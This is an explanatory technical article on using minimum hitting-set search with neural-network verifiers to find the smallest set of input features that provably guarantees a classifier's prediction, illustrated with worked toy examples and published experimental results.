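# Minimum hitting-set search for the smallest explanation of a model's prediction

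## What a minimum explanation is

A minimum explanation of a classifier's prediction is the smallest set of input features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. Minimum hitting-set search is an exact method for finding such a set. It alternates between two programs. The first proposes a set of features to keep, and the second either proves that the set is enough or returns an input that shows it is not. The method belongs to formal explainability, a branch of machine-learning research that aims to prove claims about a model's behaviour, whereas most explanation tools give estimates.

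A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For example, a bank's model labels a loan application "approve" or "refuse", and a sentiment model labels a film review "positive" or "negative". The features are the parts of the input that one can keep fixed or let vary, such as the columns of the application, the words of the review or the pixels of an image. In this line of work, an explanation of a single prediction on a single input is a set of features without scores. Better-known tools such as LIME and SHAP give every feature a number.

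### Four features and a threshold

Suppose a classifier has four features, a, b, c and d, each equal to 1 or 0. It predicts "yes" when the score 3a + 2b + 2c + d is at least 5, and "no" otherwise. The input to explain has all four features equal to 1, so its score is 8 and the prediction is "yes".

Suppose a and b stay at 1 while c and d vary. In the worst case, c and d both drop to 0, which leaves a score of 3 + 2 = 5, still a "yes". So a and b guarantee the prediction by themselves. Keeping a and d at 1 does not guarantee it, because if b and c both drop to 0, the score falls to 4 and the output changes to "no".

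For a classifier f and an input x, a set S of kept features is a *sufficient explanation* when f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed input x′ that agrees with x on S. Adding a feature to a sufficient explanation keeps it sufficient, because any input that agrees with x on the larger set also agrees with x on S. Keeping every feature is always sufficient, since the only input that agrees with x everywhere is x itself. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to look for small explanations. For example, a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that it refused them because of their entire application, but that would not help them understand the decision.

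A *subset-minimal explanation* is a sufficient explanation that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Of the 16 possible sets in the example, seven are sufficient, and three of those are subset-minimal: {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c, d}.

These three explanations can be compared using a cost function, which assigns each feature a positive number. The cost of an explanation is the sum over the features it keeps, and a *minimum explanation* is a sufficient explanation with the lowest total cost. When all features cost the same, this means the fewest features, so {a, b} and {a, c} are both minimum explanations, with two features each. But if a is a blood test that costs 5, and b, c and d are questions on a form that cost 1 each, then {a, b} and {a, c} each cost 6, and {b, c, d} is the minimum explanation because it costs only 3.

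| Features kept | Lowest score the free features can produce | Status | Cost, all features at 1 | Cost, a at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c, d | 8 | sufficient | 4 | 8 |
| a, b, d | 6 | sufficient, d is spare | 3 | 7 |
| a, b | 5 | subset-minimal | 2 | 6 |
| a, c | 5 | subset-minimal | 2 | 6 |
| b, c, d | 5 | subset-minimal | 3 | 3 |
| a, d | 4 | not sufficient | 2 | 6 |
| b, c | 4 | not sufficient | 2 | 2 |

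Because every cost is positive, dropping an unneeded feature always lowers the total cost, so a minimum explanation is also subset-minimal. A subset-minimal explanation need not be minimum, as {b, c, d} shows when costs are equal and as El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) note for explanations in general in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*. The usual shortcut, deleting features one at a time, ends at {b, c, d} if it tries dropping a first.

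Some papers call a sufficient explanation a "weak abductive explanation" and a subset-minimal one an "abductive explanation". One example is *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for querying models about such explanations. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) adds the term "minimum-size abductive explanation" for the equal-cost minimum, and explains that it is usually harder to find because one has to search among all the subset-minimal explanations for the smallest. Other papers call this minimum "cardinality-minimal" or "cardinally-minimal".

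How much the difference in size matters outside toy examples depends heavily on the model and the data. Early measurements by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, made it look minor. For small neural networks on a data set of glass samples with nine features, subset-minimal explanations averaged 7.82 features and minimum ones 7.68. On the voting records of US members of Congress (16 votes each), the averages were 4.56 and 3.46. They called the overall advantage of minimum explanations questionable, given how much longer these took to compute.

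Newer results are less reassuring about the shortcut. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add up the outputs of one small network per feature, a structure that makes the true minimum practical to compute routinely. On a breast cancer data set, the minimum explanation averaged 4.00 features, while deletion in column order averaged 16.58. On a credit data set, the averages were 3.76 and 12.42. Ordering deletions by how sensitive the output is to each feature reduced the average to 3.82 on the credit data, but only to 16.27 on the breast cancer data. Even with a good deletion order, then, the explanation is sometimes close to the minimum and sometimes about four times as large, and nobody can tell which without knowing the minimum.

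### Which values the free features may take

In the four-feature example, the free features could take any value. This is the original setting, and it is natural for a handful of yes/no features, but it can be too strict a test for continuous inputs. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) studied sentiment classifiers, which first turn each word into a vector of numbers. They argue that if every free word could become any vector, the only sufficient explanation would in most cases be the whole text. This can happen even when the vectors have only modest freedom. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation contained every word when each vector could move by a distance of 0.1.

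The *perturbation set* contains the values that features outside the explanation may take. One common choice is a bounded neighbourhood, meaning all inputs within some distance ε of the original. For text, La Malfa and colleagues preferred a box drawn around the vectors of each word's k nearest neighbours, so the vector for "wonderful" could move only within the region around words used in similar ways.

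The choice of allowed changes can change which explanations are minimal. Suppose that in the four-feature model at most one free feature may differ from the original. The largest possible loss is then 3, so the score never falls below 5 and no allowed change alters the prediction. The empty set is therefore a sufficient explanation. If two features may differ, the subset-minimal explanations are again {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c, d}.

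Empty explanations also occur in experiments. In one, Refaeli and colleagues let each feature of a breast cancer data set move by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the minimum explanation averaged 1.6% of the 30 features. That is just under half a feature per input, so the minimum explanation must have been empty for more than half of the inputs.

They also measured what happens when the neighbourhood grows. On a heart disease data set with 13 features, the average explanation grew from 29.1% of the features (about four) in the small neighbourhood to 61.2% (about eight) when continuous features could range over everything in the training data. These figures use a stricter notion of sufficiency, under which different parts of the model may assign different values to the same free feature. Greedy deletion under the ordinary notion showed similar growth, from 27.1% to 53.5%, but finished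 on only 48 and 51 of the 61 patients, respectively. An explanation's size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which perturbation set was used.

With continuous features, there are infinitely many inputs to rule out, so they can't be tried one by one. A *verifier* is a program that determines whether the prediction stays the same for all of them at once. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A network with three inputs and two classes receives the input (0, 1, 1), scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, and so predicts class 2. If the second and third inputs stay at 1 and the first can take any value from 0 to 1, carrying that interval through the network layer by layer gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. The ranges do not overlap, so the network predicts class 2 for every value of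 the first input, and the second and third inputs form a sufficient explanation. This explanation is not subset-minimal, because the third input alone is enough.

### Hitting sets, and the search in brief

Three guests are coming to breakfast. Ana drinks coffee or tea, Ben drinks coffee or juice, and Cleo drinks coffee or milk. The host can serve all three by buying only coffee. Buying tea, juice and milk would also work, but leaving out any one of those three would leave a guest with nothing to drink.

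Each of these shopping lists is a *hitting set*, which is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Here, the collection is the three guests' preferences. A *minimum hitting set* is a hitting set with the lowest total cost. If everything costs the same, that is coffee alone. If coffee costs 5 and everything else costs 1, it is tea, juice and milk.

For explanations, each allowed input with a different prediction corresponds to a guest. It differs from the original on some set of features, and every sufficient explanation must keep at least one of them. Otherwise the input would match every kept feature and still get a different prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) states that the subset-minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the "contrastive explanations", which are the minimal sets of features whose change can alter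 the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the idea, which predates its use in machine learning, to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

There may be an enormous number of sets to hit, and they are not listed in advance. *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (2011) describes a general method that starts with a candidate hitting set, finds a set that the candidate misses, records that set's elements, and revises the candidate.

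To find an explanation, the search keeps a list of feature sets, which starts out empty. It computes the smallest set of features that hits every set on the list, called the *candidate*, and a verifier checks whether the candidate is sufficient. If it is, the search returns it. If not, the verifier supplies a *counterexample*, an allowed input that agrees with the original on the candidate's features but gets a different prediction. The features on which the two inputs differ form the *disagreement set*. The search adds this set to the list and computes a new candidate. In the four-feature model, if the candidate is {a}, the verifier might return the input with a = 1 and the rest 0, which scores 3. The disagreement set is then {b, c, d}, so every later candidate will contain at least one of those three features. Ignatiev and colleagues brought this loop to machine-learning models in 2018,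 adapting an existing method for problems in propositional logic.

### What the guarantee buys

All this takes a lot of computation, and other tools return a short list of features with less. The most popular is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018. It holds some features fixed, draws random values for the others, and accepts the fixed set if the prediction almost always stays the same. The share of draws that leave the prediction unchanged is the set's "precision".

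An explanation can have very high precision without being sufficient. If it leaves 20 yes/no features free and exactly one of their 1,048,576 combinations flips the prediction, its precision is above 99.9999%, but it is not sufficient. A thousand random draws would miss the exception about 99.9% of the time, but someone looking for it, such as an attacker or a lawyer, does not draw at random.

Most such explanations fail when researchers check them with a verifier. In 2021 La Malfa and colleagues tested Anchors on sentiment classifiers, where its explanations had average precision between 0.971 and 0.996. Only 0% to 12.5% of the explanations were sufficient, depending on the network and the data set. This test is perhaps a little unfair to Anchors, which does not guarantee sufficiency and samples texts by replacing words with other words. The box used for the check also contains vectors that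 correspond to no word, so some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real text.

The pattern is much the same for images and business records, which do not have that problem. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues found that 25% of Anchors explanations were sufficient for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports under 20% on every data set it covers.

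*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives the cleanest comparison, because Bassan and colleagues kept their own algorithm and changed only the check, replacing each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced sample points. On the credit data, the sampled explanations were shorter, at 2.67 features against 3.76, because the samples missed the peaks and dips that flip the prediction and the algorithm discarded features the explanation needed. Only 31% of the sampled explanations proved sufficient on that data, and 25% on a second set of loan data.

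Verified explanations take much longer to compute than sampled ones. In the image experiments, the sampling tool Anchors took 0.56 seconds per digit and 0.14 seconds per traffic sign, while verified explanations took about two minutes per digit and nearly three hours per traffic sign, even though they were only subset-minimal. Anchors is probably the better choice for getting a rough idea of which inputs a model relies on. The guarantee is worth the extra time when a single exception would do harm, such as when a hospital wants to know which measurements settle a diagnosis whatever the values of the others. A proof that no smaller explanation exists is also useful. If even the minimum explanation of a refused loan has to include the applicant's postcode, the bank cannot blame the explanation tool for adding it unnecessarily.

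## Checking a candidate and reading off the features that disagree

Each round of the search calls the verifier once to check the candidate. The verifier fixes the candidate's features at their original values and looks for a counterexample, meaning values of the other features within the perturbation set that change the prediction. The terms in the literature can be confusing, because "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that the verifier found no counterexample and the candidate passed, while "satisfiable" (SAT) means that the candidate failed.

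In the four-feature model, checking the candidate {a} means looking for values of b, c and d, each 0 or 1, that make 3 + 2b + 2c + d at most 4. Setting b and c to 0 works for either value of d. The search fails for {a, b} because the score is then always at least 5.

With more than two labels, a "different prediction" means that some other label scores at least as high as the original. Verifiers often track this through the *margin*, the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If the margin stays above zero for every allowed input, the candidate passes. The check can skip the final softmax layer that many networks use to turn scores into probabilities, because softmax never changes which score is largest.

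This check is nearly the same as testing local robustness, which means testing whether small changes to an input can change its label. Robustness checks usually let every feature change, but this one holds the candidate's features fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, used this overlap to compute explanations with existing robustness tools, so faster tools also speed up explanations. Refaeli and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every network.

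### Writing one neuron as constraints

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One way to check a candidate is to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sum is linear, but the output is not a linear function of that sum, so each neuron needs an extra 0-or-1 variable to record whether the sum is positive.

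Let t be the neuron's weighted sum and y its output, and suppose that t always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use these constraints:

- y ≥ t
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ t − L(1 − z)
- y ≤ Uz
- z is 0 or 1

If z = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ t. Combined with the first line, this gives y = t, so the second line requires t ≥ 0. If z = 0, the fourth line forces y = 0, so the first line requires t ≤ 0. The third line then becomes 0 ≤ t − L, which always holds. So z indicates whether the neuron is on, and the constraints allow only the correct output.

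For example, Ignatiev and colleagues worked through a neuron with t = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, t ranges from −2 to 1, so L = −2 and U = 1. For the input (1, 0), t is 1, and only z = 1 satisfies all the constraints, which gives y = 1. For the input (0, 1), t is −2. Setting z = 1 would require y to be at most −2 and at least 0, so z must be 0, which gives y = 0.

The program for a whole network repeats these lines for every neuron, using the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. Three more groups of constraints turn it into a check of a candidate. The first fixes each of the candidate's features at its original value, the second lets every other feature vary within its allowed range, and the third requires a rival label to score at least as high as the original one. The z variables make the program hard to solve, because n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on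 and off.

Tight values for L and U remove many of those patterns. If the candidate holds x₁ at 0 in the neuron above, t ranges only from −2 to −1, so the neuron is off for every allowed input and the program does not need its z. Gomes and colleagues propagate intervals through the network before each solver call to tighten L and U, then delete the yes/no variables that are no longer needed. In their experiments, this cut the time to compute subset-minimal explanations by up to 89%, with the largest gains on larger networks. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues avoided L and U altogether. They wrote t as y − s, with neither y nor s negative, and used if-then constraints so that z determines which of the two must be zero. Modern MILP solvers accept such constraints directly.

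### What the solvers and verifiers return

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines true/false logic with arithmetic. Like a MILP solver, it either finds values that satisfy every constraint, which form a counterexample, or proves that there are none. Ignatiev and colleagues tried both kinds on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, allowing half an hour per data set. The MILP solver found minimum explanations for every input in nine of the twelve data sets, and the SMT solver did so in seven. The MILP solver was also faster on average on each of those seven, taking 0.29 seconds against 1.13 on the glass samples, for instance. Neither solver found any minimum explanations within an hour for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

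Faster programs written specifically for neural networks existed in 2018. Ignatiev and colleagues did not test them because successive checks in their procedure differ by only a few constraints, so they relied on a solver that could add and remove constraints without starting again. In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues used two dedicated verifiers, Marabou and Neurify, which both return a counterexample when a check fails. Refaeli and colleagues describe a newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, as the state of the art.

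α,β-CROWN and similar verifiers work by *branch and bound*, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, set out step by step. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over all allowed inputs. A bound above zero settles the matter. A bound of zero or less may point to a real counterexample, or the bound may just be loose. Suppose that the margin is y₁ − y₂ + 0.5, and that both neurons happen to output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1. The true margin is always 0.5. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated, pairs the lowest y₁ with the highest y₂, and gets −0.5.

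When the bound is inconclusive, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one half and off in the other. Each half is closer to linear, so its bounds tend to be tighter. The verifier also runs a quick search for a counterexample in each part. It stops when it finds one or when every part has a bound above zero. The number of parts can grow exponentially, so in practice verifiers run with a time limit and return "unknown" if it expires.

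### From a counterexample to a constraint on every explanation

The search uses only the disagreement set D(x′) of a counterexample x′, which lists the features where x′ differs from the original input x but not the size of the differences. For text, each word is one feature, and it belongs to D(x′) if any number in its vector has changed.

The disagreement set shares no feature with the candidate, because x′ agrees with x on everything the candidate keeps. It is also never empty, since an input that agrees with x everywhere is x itself and gets the original prediction. Different counterexamples to the same candidate can give different sets. For the candidate {a}, the input with b, c and d all at 0 gives {b, c, d}, while the one with only b and c at 0 gives {b, c}. The smaller set narrows the search more, so practical versions try to reduce the number of features on which a counterexample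 differs from x.

The method relies on the fact that *a set S is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with D(x′) for every allowed input x′ that gets a different prediction.*

Suppose first that S is sufficient, and let x′ be any allowed input whose prediction differs from that of x. If S had no feature in D(x′), then x′ would agree with x on all of S and so get the same prediction. Therefore S contains a feature from every disagreement set.

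Now suppose that S contains a feature from every disagreement set, and take any allowed x′ that agrees with x on S. If x′ got a different prediction, D(x′) would be a disagreement set with no feature in S, which contradicts the assumption. So every allowed input that agrees with x on S gets the same prediction as x, which means S is sufficient.

Every sufficient explanation must include at least one feature from each disagreement set, so a single failed check already gives the search a condition it can use. A candidate is guaranteed to be sufficient only if it hits all the disagreement sets, including those not yet found, so the verifier still has to check a candidate that hits every set on the list.

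The sufficient explanations and the hitting sets are the same sets, so the hitting sets that minimize a given quantity are also the explanations that minimize it. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) states this for size: a minimum hitting set of all the "contrastive examples" is a minimum explanation. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model or the distance measure used between inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva go through the same two steps for perturbation sets with a distance limit.

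### The sets for the four-feature model

With all four features at 1 the score is 8, and the prediction changes to "no" once the score falls by at least 4. Dropping a lowers the score by 3, dropping b or c lowers it by 2, and dropping d lowers it by 1. No single feature is enough to change the prediction, but four of the six pairs are: {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c}. The other two pairs, {b, d} and {c, d}, lower the score by only 3. All five larger sets also change the prediction, which makes nine disagreement sets in all. Each larger set contains one of the four pairs, so any set of features that hits all four pairs also hits the larger sets.

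Here are the features that each pair shares with the three subset-minimal explanations:

| Disagreement set | Score with those features at 0 | Shared with {a, b} | Shared with {a, c} | Shared with {b, c, d} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b} | 3 | a, b | a | b |
| {a, c} | 3 | a | a, c | c |
| {a, d} | 4 | a | a | d |
| {b, c} | 4 | b | c | b, c |

No cell is empty, as the proof requires. We can also find the explanations from the pairs alone. A set that contains a hits the first three pairs and needs b or c to hit the last, which gives {a, b} and {a, c}. A set without a needs b, c and d to hit the first three, and these also hit the last, so {b, c, d} is the only other minimal hitting set. The two insufficient sets in the earlier table fail because {a, d} misses the pair {b, c} and {b, c} misses the pair {a, d}.

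The pairs also show why one can't safely free every feature that passes an individual test. Here each of the four features can vary alone without changing the prediction, but varying b and c together can change it. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that two features can be irrelevant individually but critical jointly. Its method frees many features at once only when a single bound covers their combined effect.

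### Features that every explanation must keep

If the same model's threshold is raised from 5 to 6, a loss of 3 is enough to change the prediction, and dropping a by itself loses 3. The minimal disagreement sets become {a}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Hitting {a} requires keeping a, so every sufficient explanation contains it, however heavily the search penalizes it. Hitting the other three sets requires keeping at least two of b, c and d. The subset-minimal explanations are therefore {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}.

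Any disagreement set with one member works this way. One can find all such sets by running a check for each feature while holding the others at their original values. These checks are usually among the easier ones, since only one feature varies.

Sometimes the one-feature sets are enough to determine the explanation. An example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* has three yes/no features and outputs 1 when the first two are both 1 or the third is 1. At the input (1, 0, 0), the output is 0. Changing only the second feature flips the output, and so does changing only the third, so every explanation must keep both. Keeping both also guarantees an output of 0, so this pair is the only subset-minimal explanation.

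An explanation can be easy to miss without the full list of disagreement sets. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone reads or skips an item. The person skips long items, reads short items in new threads, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, the tree predicts "reads". The paper gives {length, thread} as the only explanation, but {length, author} is another. Making the item long flips the prediction, so {length} is a disagreement set. The other minimal set is {author, thread}, because changing both features flips the prediction but changing either alone does not. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {length, thread} and {length, author}. The second is a valid explanation because the tree predicts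 "reads" for any short item by a known author, whether or not the thread is new.

A fourth feature, whether the person reads at home or at work, is in neither disagreement set and in neither explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general rule that a feature appears in some subset-minimal explanation exactly when it appears in some minimal disagreement set.

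If the smallest explanation is the entire input, then freeing any single feature must allow a counterexample, so every feature is a disagreement set by itself. La Malfa and colleagues found such a case in the "lord of the rings" review, where the explanation needed all ten words at a distance of 0.1. For each word, including "of" and "the", there was a vector within 0.1 of its own that changed the predicted sentiment while the other nine words stayed the same. The explanation doesn't help a reader pick out the important words, but it shows that the classifier is very fragile around this review. The vectors that change the prediction need not belong to real words, however.

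Widening the perturbation set can enlarge the smallest explanation but never shrink it, because every counterexample in the narrow set is also in the wide one, so no disagreement set is lost. The change can be abrupt. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three numerical features, where the label is 1 if the first feature lies strictly between 0 and 2 and four times its value is at least the sum of the other two. The input is (1, 1, 1), and the distance is the sum of the changes. They show that the first feature alone is an explanation at distance 1, and that all three are necessary when there is no limit. With the first feature held at 1, the other two can raise their sum from 2 to at most 4 within distance 2, so the label stays 1. Just beyond that distance, changing either of them alone can flip the label, and the smallest explanation jumps from one feature to three.

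### Where the duality comes from

Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis deals with a device whose output shows that something in it is broken. A *conflict* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given that output. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the output. Reiter showed that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

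This carries over to a classifier when "this component works" becomes "this feature keeps its original value" and the faulty output becomes a different prediction. A conflict is then a sufficient explanation, meaning a set of features that cannot all keep their values if the prediction changes. A diagnosis is a minimal disagreement set, meaning a minimal set of features whose change permits a different prediction.

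The search algorithm came before this translation. When Ignatiev and colleagues published it in 2018, they did not prove it correct, but said that its correctness followed from the method they had adapted. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a similar result, but about rules that hold for all inputs. One of their examples predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. The rule "there are some patrons, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes" guarantees the prediction that the customer will wait. The rule "the estimated wait is over 60 minutes" guarantees the opposite prediction. The two rules contradict each other on the estimated wait. Any two rules that guarantee different predictions must contradict each other on some feature, because otherwise one input could match both rules and would need two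 predictions.

This does not determine which features of one particular input to keep. The 2020 paper with the decision tree supplied a version that does. It rewrote the explanation problem as a set of contradictory statements and then cited Reiter's theorem. The paper used the duality mainly to list explanations of both kinds, and it presents the first algorithm for enumerating abductive ones. Huang and Marques-Silva added the distance limit in 2023, which made the result usable with robustness verifiers.

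### When adding a feature can break the test

The argument relies on *monotonicity*, which means that a sufficient explanation stays sufficient when it gains features. This holds whenever the perturbation set is the same for every candidate.

Some popular tests of an explanation are not monotonic. One replaces every left-out feature with a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the average, and checks the prediction for that single input. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants who have a debt and no job, and approves everyone else. An applicant with a debt and a job is approved. Let the baseline be "no debt, no job". If the explanation keeps nothing, the test input is the baseline itself, which the model approves, so the empty set passes. If the explanation keeps only the debt, the test input has a debt and no job, which the model refuses, so the larger set fails.

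The first half of the proof fails here. The refused input differs from the applicant only in the job, so the disagreement set is {job} and, according to the proof, every valid explanation should include the job. But the empty set passed the baseline test. A search that began with the one-feature checks described above would record {job} and return an explanation larger than the baseline test requires, whereas a search that tried the empty set first would have stopped there. If the left-out features can take any value, the empty set fails and {job} is the correct minimum explanation.

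A test based on random draws has the same defect. If debt and job are each equally likely to be present or absent, the prediction stays at "approve" in 75% of draws when the explanation keeps nothing, but in only 50% when it keeps the debt. If the required precision is 70%, the empty set passes, but adding the debt makes it fail. The hitting-set argument therefore doesn't carry over to the explanations Anchors produces.

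*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies hitting sets to circuits, the internal parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It needs the same condition, and proves its duality only for monotonic tests.

### When the verifier returns "unknown"

The proof assumes that each check either proves the candidate sufficient or finds a counterexample. If a check returns "unknown", the search has to count the candidate as sufficient, count it as insufficient, or give up. Counting it as sufficient is worse than counting it as insufficient, because the search may then return a set that does not guarantee the prediction.

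Counting a timeout as a failure keeps the guarantee of sufficiency, since the search still returns only a candidate that the verifier has proved sufficient. But a timeout provides no counterexample from which to read a disagreement set. The search could record all the features outside the candidate as a disagreement set, which rules out the candidate and all its subsets. If the candidate was sufficient, this entry is false, and the search can miss the smallest explanation. Suppose the verifier times out on both {a, b} and {a, c} in the original four-feature model. The search records {c, d} and {b, d}, and now no pair of features hits every set on the list. It returns three features, which do guarantee the prediction, but it wrongly reports that no smaller explanation exists.

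Methods that rely on bounds alone have this loss by design. Their bounds never miss a real counterexample, so any set that passes is sufficient, but the bounds can be too pessimistic, so the set may contain spare features. In *FAME*, Boumazouza and colleagues first free as many pixels as their bounds allow. They then use attacks, which are quick searches for counterexamples, to confirm which of the remaining pixels are necessary, and they can finish with an exact verifier if some are still undecided. Gomes and colleagues instead send every feature that the bounds cannot clear straight to a MILP solver, which preserves both guarantees as long as the solver finishes.

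On large networks, the verifier often returns "unknown" instead of a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues computed explanations for image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, deleting features one at a time with a limit of 60 seconds per check. The verifier ran for several hours on each image and returned no counterexamples. Every pixel left in the explanation was kept because the verifier had returned "unknown", and the explanations covered so much of the image that they were of little use.

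Hitting-set search may still find counterexamples on such networks. De Palma and colleagues found many once they also let the undecided pixels vary, because a larger region contains more inputs that change the prediction. In their smaller example, a breast cancer classifier with nine features, the standard procedure found one counterexample and ran out of time on two features. With the undecided feature free to vary, it found three counterexamples and returned one "unknown". Hitting-set search starts with very small candidates, which leave almost every feature free, so counterexamples should be easiest to find in its early checks.

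The last check is more likely to be the difficult one, because it has to produce a proof. When all features have equal weight, a minimum explanation fixes the fewest features, so the verifier has to let more of them vary than it would for the explanation that one-at-a-time deletion usually reaches. Its bounds tend to be loosest when many features vary.

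## Choosing the next candidate: the hitting-set solver, costs and constraints

Each failed check adds a disagreement set to the search's list. A second program, the hitting-set solver, then finds the lowest-cost set of features that hits every set on the list. The solver takes only the list and the features' costs as input, so the same solver works whether the classifier is a neural network or a decision tree.

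### One yes/no variable per feature

Give each feature i a variable pᵢ that equals 1 if the candidate keeps the feature and 0 if the candidate leaves it free, and let cᵢ be the feature's cost. The minimum hitting set is then the solution of an integer program:

- minimise the sum of cᵢpᵢ over all features
- for every disagreement set D on the list, the sum of pᵢ over the features in D is at least 1
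- every pᵢ is 0 or 1

Once the list holds all four minimal disagreement sets of the four-feature model with threshold 5, the constraints are a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1, a + d ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1, where a is the variable for feature a, and so on. Adding the last two gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2, so no single feature hits every set. The set {a, b} hits all four, so it is a minimum hitting set.

If a costs 5 and the others cost 1, the solver minimises 5a + b + c + d. Adding the first three constraints gives 3a + b + c + d ≥ 3, and the cost is at least as large as the left-hand side, so every hitting set costs at least 3. The set {b, c, d} costs exactly 3.

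Solvers for integer programs find such combinations of constraints automatically. They first drop the requirement that the variables are whole numbers, which leaves a much easier problem called the *linear relaxation*. Its optimum can't exceed the true one, so it gives a lower bound on the cost. With only {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} on the list and a cost of 1 per feature, the relaxation sets a, b and c to one half each, for a total of 1.5. The number of features must be whole, so the true minimum is at least 2. If the bound does not establish the minimum, the solver picks a variable and tries 0 and 1 separately, much as a verifier splits on a neuron.

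The same problem can be written as weighted partial MaxSAT, an optimisation version of propositional logic. As Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) define it in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, the solver must satisfy every hard clause while maximising the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. Each disagreement set becomes a hard clause, such as "keep a or keep b". Each feature gets a soft clause, such as "do not keep a", weighted by the feature's cost.

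When a has weight 5, the soft clauses weigh 8 in total. The set {a, b} satisfies only "do not keep c" and "do not keep d", which together weigh 2. The solver chooses {b, c, d} instead because, although it satisfies only "do not keep a", that clause weighs 5. The cost of {b, c, d} is the weight of the clauses it violates, 8 − 5 = 3.

### A hard problem that grows by one constraint at a time

Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard because any set-cover problem can be turned into a hitting-set problem. For example, a broadcaster may want to reach every town with as few radio masts as possible, which is a set-cover problem. If the masts that reach each town form a disagreement set, a minimum hitting set is the smallest group of masts that covers every town. Deciding whether k masts are enough is a classic NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly.

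Each round contains two hard problems, one for the verifier and one for the hitting-set solver. The solver's problem starts out trivial, because in the first round the list of disagreement sets is empty, and so is the minimum hitting set. Each failed check then adds one constraint, which rules out the last candidate because the new disagreement set shares no feature with it.

The solver can reuse work from earlier rounds because the search never removes a constraint. Anything that follows from the old list also follows from the new one. For example, once a + d ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1 are on the list, every later candidate has at least two features. An integer-programming solver can therefore keep its lower bound, and a solver based on propositional logic can keep the clauses it has derived.

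The rejected candidate also helps the solver find the next one. Adding the lowest-cost feature of the new disagreement set to it gives a set that hits the whole list, so the new minimum cost is at least the old minimum and at most the old minimum plus that feature's cost. When all features have equal costs, the solver only has to check in each round whether another set of the same size hits the longer list. If one does, it is the next candidate. Otherwise, the old candidate plus any feature of the new disagreement set is optimal.

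Verifiers can reuse work too, as in the 2018 experiments. Hu and colleagues load the model into their solver once and pass the kept features to each check as temporary assumptions.

### When every counterexample is known at the start

The list grows slowly because the verifier has to find each counterexample in a space that is usually too large to search exhaustively. Another line of work avoids this by requiring sufficiency only over a finite sample of inputs and their predictions. A set of features is then sufficient if every input in the sample that matches the original on those features gets the same prediction as the original.

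All the disagreement sets are then available at once. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, read them off by comparing the original with every sampled input that has a different prediction, which takes time proportional to the size of the table. Their example has four yes/no features, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), with prediction 1. Four of the seven sampled inputs have prediction 0:

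| Sampled input with prediction 0 | Features on which it differs from (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

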